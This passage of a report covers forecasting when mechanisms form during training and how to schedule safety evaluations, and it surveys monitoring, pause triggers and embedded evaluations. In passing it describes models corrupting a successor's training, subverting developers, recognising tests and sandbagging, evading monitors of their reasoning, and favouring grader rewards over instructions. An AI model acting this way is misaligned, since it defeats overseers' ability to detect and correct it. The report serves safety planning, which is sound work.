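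A single model can use somewhat different heads for different examples of the same task. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the sets of 16 heads that mattered most for copying different strings overlapped by 23 per cent on average, when 5 per cent would be expected by chance. Hu and colleagues suspect that several circuits working on the same task could also explain why performance on some tasks improves faster than their formula predicts.

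A forecast of a mechanism should specify a test of that mechanism. For a circuit, this could be an attention score together with an ablation. The test inputs should include cases where the likely alternative mechanisms give different answers. If the large model passes the behavioural test without the predicted circuit, the forecast was right about the behaviour but wrong about the mechanism.

### Mechanisms nobody has named

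A forecaster can't set a threshold for a mechanism that nobody knows how to measure. Howe could predict induction because researchers had already identified the previous-token head as part of the circuit, but most of the abilities that worry safety researchers have no known early component.

General signs of change can mislead. One of Howe's probes, which needed no labels, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning before a network began to handle new examples. But it raised false alarms in a new test with predictions fixed in advance. It had mostly been detecting the researcher's changes to the training method.

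Crosscoders and susceptibilities offer a better starting point. Once researchers use them to find a new structure in small models and devise a score for it, they can forecast when it will form in a larger model, as they would for any other structure. This approach won't find mechanisms that exist only in the large model. Researchers can best prepare for those by saving frequent checkpoints throughout training. If they identify such a mechanism later, they can then find out when it formed and test whether anything in the smaller models could have predicted it.

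## Can such forecasts help schedule safety evaluations during training?

At present, such forecasts could help with planning but little else. A developer could use a forecast to decide when to save extra checkpoints and have evaluators ready. But the mechanisms whose timing researchers can predict, such as induction heads, reveal little about whether a model is dangerous. The rules and proposals of 2026 schedule evaluations by other means. If a mechanism can be measured directly, checking for it throughout training usually works better than predicting when it will form.

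### What triggers an evaluation now?

In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. It usually follows pretraining, the long stage of next-token prediction in which induction heads form. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because new abilities make AI models harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants.

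Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. Once the case is written, another team member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to start a plan for pausing every affected run. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI was still introducing these measures when it published them.

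OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The research stage focuses on containing the model, and alignment testing comes under internal deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI trains these models without an internet connection. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

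Some of this monitoring already uses the model's internal activations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers, which check these activations at every token the model generates and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as running the monitored models.

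Other triggers depend on capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached that threshold for cyberattacks, and it extended monitoring to all of the model's tool use. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy.

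Compute and the calendar play smaller roles in scheduling evaluations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarizes how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Legal compute thresholds help determine which models the framework covers. OpenAI evaluates covered models before deployment, and risk assessment "may" take place at other points in a model's life. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the EU rules also require OpenAI to reconsider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating.

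OpenAI's practice is common. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that they typically call for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment.

### Waiting periods and embedded evaluators

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang proposes that, for each new model, a developer send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights) and then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a set number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many copies work together or during long tasks.

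Training could continue during the wait. annawang considered blocking training too, but decided that this would give developers a reason to test fewer checkpoints. The rule would apply to a model family as soon as any of its checkpoints, including one from the middle of pretraining, was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would require companies to assess risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. It would also bar companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this waiting period. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports waiting periods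 but wants longer ones. His group's model suggests that a 14-day wait throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external testers have too often seen only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then a misaligned model could already have done harm inside the company, for instance by trying to corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo adds that such testing could not have caught a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, which began much earlier in development.

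Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would organize the work around a developer's safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that a developer should be able to make before continuing:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong evaluations suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
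3. It never tried to during internal deployment.
4. Monitoring would detect reasoning about subversion.

The first claim is about the whole of training, so a test at one moment cannot establish it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) therefore recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot, announced in November, in which six evaluators are to spend four months inside OpenAI, covering training, evaluations and internal deployment.

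None of the triggers in these documents is a forecast of an internal mechanism, but two of OpenAI's practices come fairly close. Its activation classifiers measure what is happening inside a model, but only in the present. In August, OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it studied smaller ones for evidence about alignment and its safeguards. Like a forecaster, it was reasoning from small runs to a large one, but about behaviour rather than internal mechanisms.

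### Three schedules for one training run

Suppose a developer plans to pretrain a model on 15 trillion tokens over 100 days. It forecasts that a mechanism will form at 2 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.3 to 3 trillion. It wants to run a full safety evaluation, which takes three days, soon after the mechanism forms.

The co-occurrence rule for facts could produce such a forecast. With OLMo-7B's threshold of about 1,000 co-occurrences, a hypothetical relation whose pairs co-occur 0.5 times per billion tokens should form by 2 trillion tokens. If the true threshold could be anywhere from 650 to 1,500, the forecast interval runs from 1.3 to 3 trillion tokens.

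On a fixed schedule, the developer runs a full evaluation on a checkpoint every 625 billion tokens, for a total of 24. The mechanism can go untested for at most 625 billion tokens, or 4.2 days.

With a **live trigger**, the developer runs a low-compute check, such as a probe or an attention score, every 10 billion tokens. It runs a full evaluation when the score crosses a threshold and another at the end of training. If there are no false alarms, that makes 1,500 checks and two full evaluations. The longest delay before detection is 10 billion tokens, or 1.6 hours.

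With a forecast window of 1.3 to 3 trillion tokens, the developer tests every 100 billion tokens within the window, which takes 18 evaluations, and then every 2 trillion until training ends, which takes six more. The total is again 24. If the mechanism forms within the window, the next evaluation comes at most 100 billion tokens, or 16 hours, later.

| Schedule | Full evaluations | Longest delay if it forms within the interval (billion tokens) | Longest delay if it forms later (billion tokens) |
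|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | 24 | 625 | 625 |
| Live trigger, score works | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Live trigger, score fails | 1 | 13,700 | 12,000 |
| Forecast window | 24 | 100 | 2,000 |

Scheduling the same number of evaluations around the forecast cuts the longest delay between the mechanism forming and the next test by a factor of six if the forecast is right, but roughly triples it if the mechanism forms late. If the mechanism forms before 1.3 trillion tokens, the delay could be almost that long, because the window schedule has no earlier test. The fixed schedule would need 150 evaluations to guarantee a delay of no more than 100 billion tokens throughout the run.

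Whether the window is worth using depends on how often the interval is right. On average the fixed schedule finds the mechanism after about 310 billion tokens, half the gap between tests. The window schedule takes 50 billion when the interval is right and, if every miss is a late one, about 1,000 billion when it is wrong. If p is the share of forecasts whose interval covers the result, the two schedules are equally fast when

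50p + 1,000(1 − p) = 312.5

which gives p ≈ 0.72. A 90 per cent interval that really covers the result 90 per cent of the time would reduce the average delay to 145 billion tokens. But it would take only a moderate amount of overconfidence to lose the whole advantage, and nobody has made enough forecasts of mechanisms in large models to know how often their intervals are right.

The gain is also smaller in days than in tokens. Because an evaluation takes three days, the developer has the results at most 3.7 days after the mechanism forms with the window schedule, about half the 7.2 days with the fixed one. If the developer had to wait at least 10 days before using any checkpoint, as annawang proposes, it would have the results under either schedule before it could use the first checkpoint with the mechanism for anything else.

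All these figures assume that a full evaluation always detects the ability it tests for. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but cannot establish an upper limit. OpenAI's governance framework likewise treats a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound. Running an evaluation 18 times in quick succession won't help much if the test is too weak.

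### Why forecast something that can be measured?

The live trigger beats both other schedules when its score works, and it takes little compute. Suppose each check runs 10 million tokens through the model. Running a token through a model takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so all 1,500 checks would use as much compute as training on 5 billion tokens, or 0.03 per cent of the run.

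Forecasting still requires such a score, because the developer must measure the mechanism in small models to fit the forecast. The developer can then usually apply the same score to the large model, so the case for relying on a forecast instead is weak. If the score stops working in larger models, for example because they do the same job with a different mechanism, a forecast based on it will probably fail too.

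False alarms are more of a problem. If 1 per cent of the checks wrongly crossed the threshold, the developer would face about 15 unnecessary evaluations, and the live schedule would lose much of its advantage. The developer could require two consecutive positive checks, but this would add another 10 billion tokens of delay, and neighbouring checkpoints are so similar that they may well share the same error. A forecast could help by showing which alarms are unexpected. If the developer expects the mechanism at 2 trillion tokens and an alarm comes at 0.2 trillion, there is reason to recheck the score before booking a full evaluation. Dismissing the alarm would be a mistake, though, because the forecast may be wrong.

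A better reason to forecast is that a live score gives no advance notice. In the forecast window, a new three-day evaluation starts every 16 hours, so up to five run at once, and the developer needs enough staff and computing time for them from about day 9 to day 23. It can't hire evaluators or reserve thousands of chips in the 1.6 hours between two checks. Even under the live schedule, where only one evaluation is likely, an outside evaluator can use a forecast to decide which fortnight to keep free.

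A forecast can also reduce the storage needed for checkpoints. A checkpoint of a model with 1 trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, not counting the optimizer's data. Keeping one every 10 billion tokens would take 3,000 terabytes over the whole run, but only about 340 if they were kept just inside the forecast interval.

Those checkpoints can make up for infrequent testing. Suppose scheduled tests find no mechanism at 1.875 trillion tokens but find it at 2.5 trillion. If checkpoints were saved every 10 billion tokens in between, the developer can test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Six tests are enough to date the mechanism to within 10 billion tokens, provided that it stays once it has formed. The developer can then examine the training data from that period. Bu reports that OpenAI wants its researchers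 to trace serious cases of misalignment to their causes by rerunning or altering parts of training. They can only restart training from a saved checkpoint.

If planning is the main use, the developer should make the forecast before the run starts, and could share it. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that companies tell the public or trusted partners in advance how capable they expect a model to be, whether it will approach any risk threshold, and how they will monitor it during training. Such a notice could easily include forecasts of when a few mechanisms will form. These would also add to the record of correct and incorrect forecasts needed to choose between the schedules.

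### Induction heads form too early

In a frontier run of 15 trillion tokens, induction heads would form after an estimated 2 to 13 billion tokens, or 0.01 to 0.09 per cent of the way through. That is within about the first two hours of the 100-day run. The model can barely write a coherent page at that point, so an evaluation for dangerous abilities would find nothing. Nearly every language model forms induction heads, so their arrival does not help distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

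Induction heads are arguably useful for testing whether forecasts across model sizes can work at all. Other internal changes come late enough to matter for scheduling. In one OLMo 2 model, the number of retrieval heads seemed to rise at about 2 trillion tokens, and a rare factual relation could take as long to form.

Late mechanisms are harder to forecast, however, because the small models also have to train for longer. A ladder of 20 runs, five at each of four sizes from 50 million to 3.2 billion parameters, uses very little compute if each run can stop at 10 billion tokens. To catch a mechanism that might form as late as 3 trillion tokens, every run has to continue to that point. The ladder would then use a third of the compute needed to train a 12.8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. For a model with 1 trillion parameters the share falls to 0.4 per cent, which a developer could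 easily spare, but the forecast would have to extrapolate to a model about 300 times the size of the largest one in the ladder.

For now, hazardous knowledge looks like the most promising target for such forecasts. A developer could count how often the names and properties of dangerous materials appear together in its training text, and use the counts to estimate when the model will represent the connection. Nobody seems to have tried this, and a model needs much more than a few facts to help with a weapon. A developer worried by the counts could also remove the documents, which would be simpler than scheduling a test around them.

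### The mechanisms of most concern have no formula

The timing formulas cover copying, factual relations and other fairly simple tasks. Safety researchers worry more about deception and models that notice they are being tested. The loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's governance framework suggest what a useful forecast would have to cover. At the first tier, a model can recognize an evaluation if prompted and may subtly underperform when told to. At the second, it can reliably evade detection across many kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its written reasoning.

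These are descriptions of behaviour, and several different mechanisms could produce each of them, so there is no agreed component to score. The closest thing that researchers have tracked during training is the linear representation of truth, which strengthened gradually in Pythia with no obvious point at which it formed. A model that represents truth isn't necessarily deceptive, because answering honestly also requires something like that representation.

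A forecast of when a model will start to recognise tests would be very useful, if anyone could make one, because it would change which tests evaluators run as well as when they run them. Barez and colleagues point out that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust against a model that only appears to be aligned. Behavioural tests should be more trustworthy on checkpoints from before the model can tell that it is being tested, and after that point evaluators would know to rely more on internal evidence. The early checkpoints would also be less capable, so a clean result would be only limited evidence about the finished model.

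To forecast test recognition this way, researchers would first have to find a component of it in models small enough to train many times. Many small models probably can't recognize a test, so forecasters would have few or no formation points to fit.

### Much of the relevant behaviour arises after pretraining

During pretraining, a model only predicts text. It doesn't run code or pursue tasks unless someone uses a checkpoint for that. OpenAI's guidelines focus on reinforcement learning, where models act, use tools and can learn that cheating earns a high score. Apollo Research reports from joint work with OpenAI that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over the user's instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership.

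The timing laws do not extend to reinforcement learning. They measure training in tokens of fixed text that every model reads, but here each model learns from its own attempts, so two models given the same tasks get different training data. Batch size and context size would also mean something different, because attempts vary in length. A small model that never solves a task earns no reward to learn from, so the mechanism might not form in any of the small runs.

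Researchers could still apply the same method. The drift that Apollo describes is a curve measured during training, so they could measure it in models of several sizes, choose a clock such as the number of attempts, and predict the curve for a larger run before it starts. OpenAI's smaller runs from August could have supplied data for such a test. Until someone publishes one, forecasts from pretraining should not affect the timing of evaluations during reinforcement learning.

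For most purposes, the boundary between the two stages is a natural time to test, and the developer doesn't need a forecast because it knows when pretraining will end. It can then measure every mechanism it has a score for before the model begins to act. Finding a mechanism sooner helps only if the developer would do something about it. If it would stop and restart with different data, finding the problem at 2 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion saves 87 per cent of the compute for the run. Waiting does little harm if the developer would finish pretraining regardless and use no checkpoints in the meantime.

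### A forecast could become an excuse

A company under pressure to move quickly might cite a forecast that a mechanism will form at 2 trillion tokens as a reason not to test at 1 trillion. The window schedule above skips that test, along with all others before 1.3 trillion. The risk is greater if the company makes the forecast itself and nobody outside has seen the data behind it.

The simplest protection against a wrong forecast is to let forecasts add evaluations but never remove them. In the invented run, the developer would keep the 24 fixed tests and add the 18 in the window, for a total of 42. The longest delay would be 100 billion tokens inside the window and 625 billion everywhere else. A wrong forecast would waste some effort but would not lengthen the gaps between the fixed tests. However, the developer would run 75 per cent more evaluations than under the fixed schedule alone,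 which is a large increase for a forecast of unknown quality. A developer with a working score could get a faster warning by combining the fixed tests with the live trigger, and use the forecast only to decide when to have people and storage ready.
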